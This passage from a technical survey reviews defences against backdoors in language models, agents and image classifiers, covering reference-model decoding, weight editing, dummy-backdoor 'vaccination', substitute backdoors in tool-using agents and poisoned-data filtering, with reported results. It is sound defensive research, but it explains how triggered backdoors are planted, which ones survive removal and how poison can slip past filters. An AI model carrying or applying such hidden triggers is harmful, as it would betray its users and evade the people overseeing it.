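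A poisoned teacher may still be useful if its backdoor differs from the one in the model being repaired. *CleanGen* (2024) uses a second model, called the reference model, while the suspect model generates text. A backdoored model gives unusually high probability to the tokens the attacker wants, so the defence replaces suspicious tokens with ones from the reference model. This still worked when the reference model had a backdoor from another attacker. It might fail if both models had similar backdoors, which could happen if they had learned from the same poisoned web pages.

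Other repairs combine the backdoored model's weights with those of a trusted model. Fine-mixing, which *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes, mixes the backdoored weights with clean pretrained ones and then fine-tunes the result on a small clean set. *Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on clean data amounting to less than 10% of the training samples, then merges it with the backdoored model.

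*Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find the pattern their differences share, then suppresses that pattern in the suspect model. The defender can build these pairs in advance and reuse them, but still needs clean models to build them.

OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compares the suspect model's weight changes with those of a "pseudo-benign" model, which the defender makes by fine-tuning the original pretrained weights for a few steps. This comparison is reasonable if the attacker poisoned only the later fine-tuning. If the pretrained weights already contain the backdoor, both models start with it, and comparing their later changes probably won't reveal it.

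*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, ICLR 2026) describes a defense that needs no clean reference. The defender plants several synthetic backdoors and looks for weight changes they share. The defender then suppresses the parts of the network where these changes coincide and fine-tunes the model to complete the repair.

Instead of a trusted model, this method relies on the assumption that different backdoors change a network in similar ways, so the defender can use their own backdoors to locate the attacker's. Kim and colleagues tested it under the name BD-VAX. It reduced average ASR to 37.58% on Gemma and 27.75% on Qwen, much lower than clean fine-tuning did, but with standard deviations of about 30 points. The assumption seems to hold for some backdoors and not for others.

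### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Bouger and colleagues tested a similar idea by removing one known backdoor and checking what happened to the rest. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors:

| Class | What the backdoors do |
|---|---|
| Language switching | Continue in French, or in German |
| Sentiment steering | Describe a positive situation, or a negative one |
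| Fixed continuation | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Case manipulation | Write only in capitals, or only in lower case |

Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of web texts and kept the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. Twenty batches, containing about 200 triggered texts, were enough. A control run on clean text alone left every backdoor in place, so forgetting from further training can't explain the other results.

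On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their ASR stayed close to 100% on average when the researchers removed backdoors from other classes. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a more robust mechanism than a general change of behaviour does.

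The Gaperon models provide a more realistic test, because their makers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing one of these removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues added later, also weakened both. A defender might therefore be able to weaken an old backdoor by planting and removing a new one.

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, the researchers compared how much each one changed the different parts of the network:

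CASD(i, j) = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|

CASD stands for cross activation shift distance. For each part of the network, dᵢ is the average change in its activations after removal i, measured on texts containing backdoor j's trigger. The value dⱼ is the same measurement after removing backdoor j directly. A small total means that removal i and the direct removal changed the network by similar amounts in similar places.

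ASR usually stayed high until this distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the distance and ASR was about 0.9 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 for Gaperon. Part of this correlation may arise because both can fall as a removal run goes on. The distance measures how much each part changed, but not in which direction. A defender can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor because it requires the trigger.

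Bouger and colleagues point to a more serious limitation, which is that all the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. In one test, the researchers replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They tried only one such pair, so the results are inconclusive.

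They propose using this effect as a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them. Removal changed scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by half a point or less on three of the larger models and on Qwen3-1.7B. Developers would also have to account for the loss from planting the backdoors, which was larger than the change from removal on the Qwen models. Planting lowered the MMLU score from 60.3 to 54.0 on Qwen3-1.7B and from 74.7 to 70.0 on Qwen3-8B, probably because of the extra training on web text.

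### A dummy backdoor with the same aim

Iwahana and colleagues kept the attacker's aim the same and varied the form of the trigger. They measured the size and direction of the change each trigger caused in the model's activations. For backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, these changes were similar across triggers in the middle and later layers. The cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

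Their repair uses this overlap. For a model that someone has already trained, the defender takes two steps:

1. Plant a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 200 examples in which a known trigger leads to the bad behaviour. Include examples of refusals without the trigger, so that the model's normal caution survives.
2. Remove the dummy by fine-tuning on 200 examples in which the same trigger leads to a refusal.

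The table compares this with other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. CROW trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations. BEEAR looks for changes to the activations that cause harmful answers and trains the model to refuse despite them. The figures are ASR:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
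| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

BEEAR's low figure for the random string came with a large drop in the model's helpfulness score, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, the score rose slightly, to 5.44. On Mistral-7B, however, the dummy method lowered the score from 4.63 to 4.04 for the same kind of attack.

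The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prove that the overlap between backdoors explains the difference. The baseline was trained on refusals of plain harmful requests, while the second step of the dummy method used requests containing a strange word. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests whatever odd text they contain. Running the second step on a model without a dummy backdoor would help distinguish between the two explanations.

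Some of what the repair fixed in the writing-style tests may have been an ordinary weakness in safety training. When Iwahana and colleagues used biblical style as the dummy trigger, it already worked on 72% to 86% of requests before they planted it, so this style seems to get past the models' refusals without any backdoor of its own.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected a hidden backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different aims, but this would take more resources, might harm the model, and would still not cover any aim the defender hadn't thought of.

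### Substitute backdoors in agents

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can also remove another with a different behaviour if their triggers look alike. Iwahana and colleagues found that this can also happen with different triggers when the behaviour is the same. An unknown backdoor may differ from the defender's in both trigger and behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested this case in agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, files and bank accounts.

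They trained Qwen3-8B to carry out a harmful action whenever it met a trigger, such as a particular location or a request in a particular language. They then fine-tuned the model on a substitute backdoor with a different trigger and a different action. They ran 115 such experiments, but the substitute failed to take hold in 15. In the other 100, the original backdoor met one of four fates:

| Original backdoor after training on the substitute | Experiments |
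|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original action gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

The paper's headline figure of about 56% is a share of the 100 successful installations, and the share of all 115 experiments is 49%. The figure also needs a comparison with training on ordinary agent tasks alone, because half of the examples used to plant the substitute were ordinary tasks, which may have erased some of the original backdoors on their own.

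Huang and colleagues call the 19 cases "rerouted" because the old trigger can start the new action. In 8 of them, it did so at least half the time. The substitute actions in the experiment were also harmful. Rerouting would matter less in practice, because a defender can choose a harmless substitute.

The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This result may depend on how the researchers built the backdoors. They trained the agent to announce each trigger, and triggers of the same type shared an announcement, such as "Language trigger detected!" The substitute backdoor could then take over the link between that phrase and the action. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so the pattern may not hold for real attacks.

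In the second stage, Huang and colleagues removed the substitute by retraining the agent to behave harmlessly when it encountered the substitute's trigger. In 22 runs the agent learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of them. In 18 other runs it learned to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, and the ASR ended below 5% in 14. These runs included relatively few of the original backdoors that had persisted through the first stage, so they provide weaker evidence about the backdoors that are hardest to remove.

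Learning to ignore the trigger may work better than learning to decline, because it weakens the agent's recognition of the trigger as well as the action that follows. In the runs where the agent learned to decline, it still recognised the substitute's trigger every time. Even after a successful repair, a probe of one model's inner layers found faint traces of the original trigger, much as repaired image models kept part of their old response.

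Several backdoors planted together were harder to erase. Training on a substitute erased only 28 of 78 (36%). But when the researchers unlearned one backdoor using its original trigger, which a defender would not normally know, 52 of 60 others fell below 5%.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker had made the poisoned examples. In five pairs where the backdoor had persisted, the researchers changed only the model that wrote those examples. The new backdoors worked just as well at first, but four of the five disappeared after training on the substitute. A high ASR before repair is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a backdoor will be to remove. All these results come from one model and one set of agent tasks.

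### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has already found the trigger, which makes the task much easier. Their method, NEEDLE, changes the weights directly, without further training in the usual sense. It needs neither a clean reference model nor the poisoned data.

The defender compares the model's average activations on responses to triggered and ordinary prompts. The difference gives a backdoor direction, b, at each layer. The simplest edit is to change W, a matrix through which a layer adds to the model's activations, so that it adds nothing along b. But in these models b overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so this edit also made the models less safe.

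NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and uses only the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − R Rᵀb

W_new = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The refusal part stays the same because u is at right angles to every refusal direction, so RᵀW_new = RᵀW. The backdoor part cancels because bᵀu = ‖u‖², so bᵀW_new = 0.

Suppose, for example, that the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is (2, 1). The simple edit changes the column to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor part but cuts the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. With NEEDLE, u is (0, 0.8) and the column becomes (2, −1.5), which removes the backdoor part (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0) and keeps the refusal part at 2.

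Editing one layer changes the next layer's input, so NEEDLE edits the layers in order and makes a small correction after each. In one test on Gemma, the simple edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the full method.

The table shows average ASR over six attacks:

| Repair | Trigger known? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% |
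| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25% | 65.42% |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | 63.25% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58% | 27.75% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with clean answers | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% |

NEEDLE lowered average test scores by less than 1%, while CROW lowered them by 14.8% on Gemma. But the first three repairs didn't use the trigger, so only the fourth is roughly comparable to NEEDLE.

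That comparison depends on the attack. Two of the six attacks made the model insert a secret key into code it wrote, and their ASR was still between 84% and 91.5% after fine-tuning on triggered prompts. The other four, which made the model produce insults or needless refusals, had an ASR of at most 1% after fine-tuning, and NEEDLE did worse against them in most cases. Fine-tuning probably failed on the code attacks because its prompts were general instructions, while NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction for those two attacks. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts might have worked too. Even with the real trigger and clean answers, retraining may not remove a backdoor if the data leaves out the kind of task where it acts.

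NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, leaving an ASR of up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. For these backdoors, the method has to remove the refusals the attacker introduced while preserving the model's other refusals.

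## Filtering and other substitutes for a trusted set

A defender who can't afford a verified clean set, or can't be sure that a set is clean, can try to filter one out of the poisoned data or use a method that needs only a few clean images or none. Each of these methods replaces the clean set with another assumption, just as reference-free purification of language models assumes that different backdoors resemble one another. Most of them also need the suspect training data, which someone who only downloaded the model doesn't have.

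### Sorting images with CLIP

META-SIFT sorts a dataset using only the dataset itself. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* also uses CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions. Given a photograph and a list of class names, CLIP estimates how well each name fits. It is often less accurate than a model trained for the task, but the attacker's labels don't affect its estimates because it needs no training on the defender's data.

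The method, CGD, gives every training image two scores of the form

S = −log p(y | x)

where x is the image, y is its label in the suspect dataset, and p is the probability that a model gives that label. The researchers call S an entropy score, although it is really the model's loss on the label.

The first score, S, comes from CLIP, and a high value suggests that a label is false. If CLIP assigns the label "frog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a frog, S is 0.11. If an attacker adds a patch to the picture and labels it "bird", and CLIP assigns that label a probability of 0.001, S is 6.9.

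The second score comes from a model that the defender has trained on the suspect data for five passes, and a low score suggests poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the label matches the image, so CLIP does not flag it. But the trigger is so easy to learn that the model quickly becomes very confident about the poisoned images, which gives them low scores.

CGD ranks the images by each score and divides them at fixed points:

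- An image counts as clean if it is outside both the 20% with the highest CLIP scores and the 20% with the lowest scores from the suspect model.
- It counts as poisoned if it is in the top 10% for CLIP or the bottom 10% for the suspect model.
- The remaining images belong to neither part.

About 70% of the dataset ends up in the clean part. Because the cut-offs are fixed, the poisoned part always contains at least 10% of the dataset. If the attacker poisoned only 5%, at least half of that part is actually clean.

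Both scores are necessary. When the researchers sorted by CLIP's score alone, the repaired models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.4% for clean-label attacks. With only the suspect model's score, the average was 57.7% for WaNet and similar attacks. With both scores, the average was at most 0.3% for every type of attack.

CGD also repairs the backdoored model by fine-tuning it on the clean part of the data. On the poisoned part, it trains the model away from the given labels and towards CLIP's predictions. Over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2% and clean accuracy (ACC) rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Some of that rise may be due to undertraining of the original models, a fault the TARE study found in BackdoorBench's settings, since ACC rose by 2.6 to 3.6 points for the three attacks affected.

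### Other repairs on the filtered images

A defender can also use the clean part as the clean set for a different repair. CGD's developers tested this with fine-pruning, mode connectivity repair (MCR), I-BAU and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. They ran each repair against 11 attacks and counted an ASR of 20% or less as a success:

| Repair | 5% guaranteed clean data | Filtered from all the poisoned data | Filtered from a tenth of it |
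|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| ANP | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| I-BAU | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| MCR | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Total | 23 of 44 | 35 of 44 | 25 of 44 |

The repairs succeeded about 50% more often with the whole poisoned dataset to filter than with guaranteed clean data. With a tenth of the poisoned dataset, they succeeded about as often as with clean data. A threshold of 20% is lenient, but the pattern is the same at 5%, where the totals would be 17, 25 and 18.

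Half of the improvement came from MCR, whose average ASR fell from 56.2% to 10.9%. I-BAU's average was 19.6% with guaranteed clean data and 19.7% with the filtered images. The tests did not include Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) or SEAM.

### Why quantity can outweigh purity

The guaranteed clean set contained 2,500 images, while the filtered set from the whole dataset contained about 35,000. Even filtering a tenth of the poisoned data leaves about 3,500 images. The researchers think the larger amount of clean data explains most of the improvement.

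A larger set can dilute the effect of a few stray poisoned images. In the earlier illustration of I-BAU's weakness, eight poisoned images influenced the model almost as much as 992 clean ones. In a set of 35,000, the clean images would have about 44 times as much influence as the same eight. Dilution works only if the number of poisoned images doesn't grow with the set, so the defender has to filter the data first.

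The poisoned images that the filter misses may also be less harmful. In one test, the attacker tried to avoid detection by hiding random parts of a striped trigger and making it fainter. The filter missed many poisoned images, but most of those had a weak trigger, and CGD still reduced ASR to 2.4% or less.

The amount of data doesn't explain everything, though. Plain fine-tuning on the filtered images, the first part of CGD's repair, still left an average ASR of 86.3% when used alone. The remaining poisoned images may have preserved the backdoor, or the model may already have fitted the filtered images too well to change much.

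I-BAU also failed badly in one case with the filtered images. Against GCB, an attack that changes only labels, it left an ASR of 86.4%, compared with 12.8% when it used guaranteed clean data. This resembles I-BAU's failure in the META-SIFT study. The researchers would also have needed to test 35,000 guaranteed clean images to separate the effects of size and purity.

### What vouches for CLIP

CGD replaces the trusted images with a trusted model, CLIP. CLIP must recognise the classes well enough to detect false labels and must not contain the attacker's backdoor.

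The evidence on the first requirement is good. The researchers tested three attacks on each of 17 datasets, and ASR after CGD was at most 12.4% in 50 of the 51 cases. The exception was the BPP attack on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where ASR stayed at 100%. CLIP classified only 13.4% of those images correctly, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. With another version of CLIP, which classified 38.8% correctly, ASR fell to 2.6%.

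Specialised data may need a specialised model. On a two-class set of medical images, ordinary CLIP left an ASR of 69.5%, while a medical version left 6.1%. A defender can compare versions by how often their predictions match the labels in the suspect dataset, since most of those labels are correct.

The second requirement is harder to check. The main tests used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images and captions. Attackers can poison this kind of data through lapsed domains.

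CGD was therefore tested using versions of CLIP with a BadNets backdoor, including one with the same trigger and target as the poisoned dataset. That version should score a patched frog labelled "bird" as clean. But the suspect model had learned the patch quickly, so its own score still showed that the image was poisoned. After the repair, neither CLIP's trigger nor the original one worked more than 0.6% of the time.

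A BadNets patch is the easiest case because either score can detect it. For WaNet and similar attacks, the suspect model's score was a poor filter on its own, so a version of CLIP with the same backdoor might let the poison through, though the experiments didn't include this case. To exploit this, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in both CLIP's training data and the defender's, which is much harder than poisoning only one.

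### Distillation without labels

A defender who has only the model can't use CGD but may have plenty of unlabelled images. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang and colleagues (2023) copy the suspect model, reset some of the weights in each layer of the copy to random values, and train this student to reproduce the suspect model's outputs on unlabelled images. A backdoored model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so the student should relearn the real task and not the backdoor.

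Pang and colleagues report that their method works about as well as repairs that use labelled data, and that results are promising even with images from a different source. The method avoids the cost of labelling and the risk of false labels in the clean set.

The defender still has to assume that the trigger doesn't appear in the images. If it does, the suspect model gives those images the attacker's label, and the student learns the backdoor from them. The DAR attack shows that this can happen even with untampered photographs, although its students were new networks, not partly reset copies.

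### Trapping the backdoor in a replaceable part

The method of Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, still uses a clean set, but only to retrain a small part of the network. The defender trains the network on the poisoned data in a way that should confine the backdoor to that part:

1. Divide the network into a large early part, the stem, and a small final part, the classification head. Attach a second head that has to redraw the original image from the stem's output, and train all three together.
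2. Discard both heads. Freeze the stem and train a new classification head on the clean set.

The first stage minimises

L = classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss

with λ set to 10. A stem that preserves enough detail to redraw a car is less likely to make a triggered car look like an aeroplane to the head. The link between the trigger and the label "aeroplane" should then form in the head, which the defender replaces.

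Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, using WRN-16-1, the network from the original NAD tests. With 5% clean data, the defense lowered the average attack success rate from 97.95% to 4.75%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.54% to 82.93%. NAD did worse on both measures, with an attack success rate of 14.79% and clean accuracy of 78.66%.

The redrawing task was essential. Against one faint trigger, replacing the head left ASR at 0.72% when the stem had trained on this task, but at 99.99% when it hadn't. The size of the head also mattered. Replacing only the final layer left ASR above 96% in four tests. Replacing five layers removed most of the backdoors but lowered ACC to about 75%, because the clean set was too small to retrain so much of the network. The main tests replaced three layers.

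The size of the clean set mainly affected accuracy. Against the same faint trigger, 250 clean images gave an attack success rate of 0.77% and an accuracy of 72.00%, while 2,500 gave 0.74% and 84.01%. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison for only one attack, but it suggests that a defender with very few clean images could still remove a backdoor, though the model would be less accurate.

The clean set probably still has to be free of triggers. The original head reaches an ASR of 99.96% using the stem's output, so that output still contains enough information to recognise the trigger. The new head might learn the same response from a few triggered images in the clean set. Wang and colleagues did not test this, or any poisoning rate below 5%.

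The defence also assumes that the backdoor ends up in the last few layers, but Wang and colleagues report that the defence still worked against an attack that pushes the backdoor into earlier layers. On unpoisoned data, the method reduces accuracy to 83.87%, compared with 89.81% for ordinary training.

### Training on poisoned data alone

MeCa, the method of Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, uses no clean set at all. It relies on the assumption that a backdoored model's predictions are more stable for poisoned images than for clean ones, because the trigger is such strong evidence for the target label. The method has three stages:

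1. Train a model on the suspect data. Cover a random patch of each image with noise designed to raise the model's loss, and measure how much its prediction changes.
2. Treat the images with the largest changes as clean. Train the model to get them wrong while it continues to learn from the rest, and repeat. The model gradually loses the real task and keeps the backdoor.
3. Treat every image that this model misclassifies as clean, and train a new model on those images.

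Pu and colleagues tested five attacks at 5% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 88.36% to 0.53%, while ACC fell only from 87.12% to 85.14%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with fewer than 10,000 training images, ASR fell from 84.28% to zero, but ACC fell from 94.14% to 70.20%. Pu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is clearly not true of Imagenette. Fine-tuning on Imagenette gave a slightly lower ACC of 68.09% and left ASR at 60.72%.

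ASR was exactly zero in 18 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, which is hard to believe because a model that misclassifies 30% of ordinary images should sometimes predict the target class by accident. The third stage may explain this by discarding the target class. A model that gives nearly every image the target label classifies the images in that class correctly, so MeCa would treat them as poisoned. The new model would then never learn the class, and its ASR would be zero.

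On a dataset with ten equal classes, such a model could be at most 90% accurate, and all ten of MeCa's results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are below that. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. MeCa's accuracy on the target class alone would show whether it is correct.

Other methods assume nearly the opposite. META-SIFT crops and blurs images partly because this rarely changes predictions on clean ones. One of the defences that Pu and colleagues compare with MeCa looks for poisoned images by their greater sensitivity to rotation and similar changes. Both assumptions can hold, because rotating an image moves a trigger patch in the corner, while noise elsewhere leaves the patch intact. A filter's success therefore depends on how the chosen disturbance affects the unknown trigger.

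Pu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that poisoned images withstand disturbance. The argument applies when the numbers of poisoned and clean images are nearly equal, so it provides little support for tests in which 5% of the images are poisoned.

### Security data without a verified set

After SEAM did poorly on their botnet detector, Severi and colleagues designed a defence for security classifiers that needs no verified data. Because attackers in this setting usually poison only benign samples, the method searches only that class:

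1. Use a decision tree to find the features that matter most for the classification. Severi and colleagues kept 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for program files.
2. Group the benign samples by how densely they cluster on those features. Poisoned samples share the trigger's values, so they should form a few small groups.
3. Train a model on the largest group and all the malicious samples. Add the groups on which it has the lowest loss, 5% of the groups at a time, and retrain after each addition.
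4. Stop when 80% of the groups are in. Either discard the rest or overwrite their most important features with values from accepted samples, then train the final model.

The method changes only the data, so it also works for collections of decision trees, which SEAM can't repair. On a tree-based botnet detector, the attack had an ASR of 50.70% to 88.45%, depending on the amount of poison. Discarding the suspicious groups reduced this to between 0% and 6.45%. Overwriting left an ASR of up to 10.95%, but the detector then raised false alarms on at most 0.08% of benign traffic, compared with up to 0.21% after discarding.

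Results were weaker for detecting malicious program files. Discarding left an ASR of 6% to 21%, and overwriting failed. With 2% of the data poisoned, ASR rose from 59.42% to 68.18%.

Instead of relying on a verified set, the defender assumes that the largest benign group is clean, that poisoned samples cluster together and that nobody has tampered with the malicious samples. Severi and colleagues point out that an attacker could scatter the poison among the groups by including some unimportant features in the trigger, although this would probably weaken the attack. A stealthier trigger that imitates real traffic already got more poison past the filter, but it did less damage because the attack itself was weaker.

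### Synthetic images as a clean set

A defender could also create the clean set with an image generator, which can produce as many labelled pictures as the defender wants. The earlier fine-tuning test by Wei and colleagues suggests that generated pictures can work almost as well as real ones, at least against a BadNets patch.

This approach assumes that the generator and whoever runs it can be trusted. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (February 2026), Xiang, Zhao and colleagues showed that generated images can carry a backdoor. They studied small datasets enlarged with four generated images for each real one. The attacker hid a trigger in generated images that made up 20% of the target class and left the labels correct.

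The average attack success rate (ASR) over six datasets was 71.74%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The ASR ranged from 39.91% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.27% on a small version of CIFAR-10. A defence that uses an image generator to clean the training data still left an ASR between 51.20% and 81.50% on three of the datasets.

People could not find the poisoned images either. Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what triggers typically look like and showed them groups of five generated images, one of them poisoned. They chose the wrong image 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing, so checking synthetic images by eye would not help against this attack.

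These experiments tested the images as training data for a new model, not as a clean set for repairing an existing one. A repair uses fewer images and less training, which might not be enough to plant the backdoor.

The attacker also has to interfere with the generation process, so a defender who runs an unaltered generator avoids this attack. Older clean-label attacks transferred poorly to generated images; the average ASR of one, COMBAT, fell from 22.70% to 7.86%. But a defender who buys synthetic images or uses someone else's generation service has to trust the supplier, just as with real photographs.
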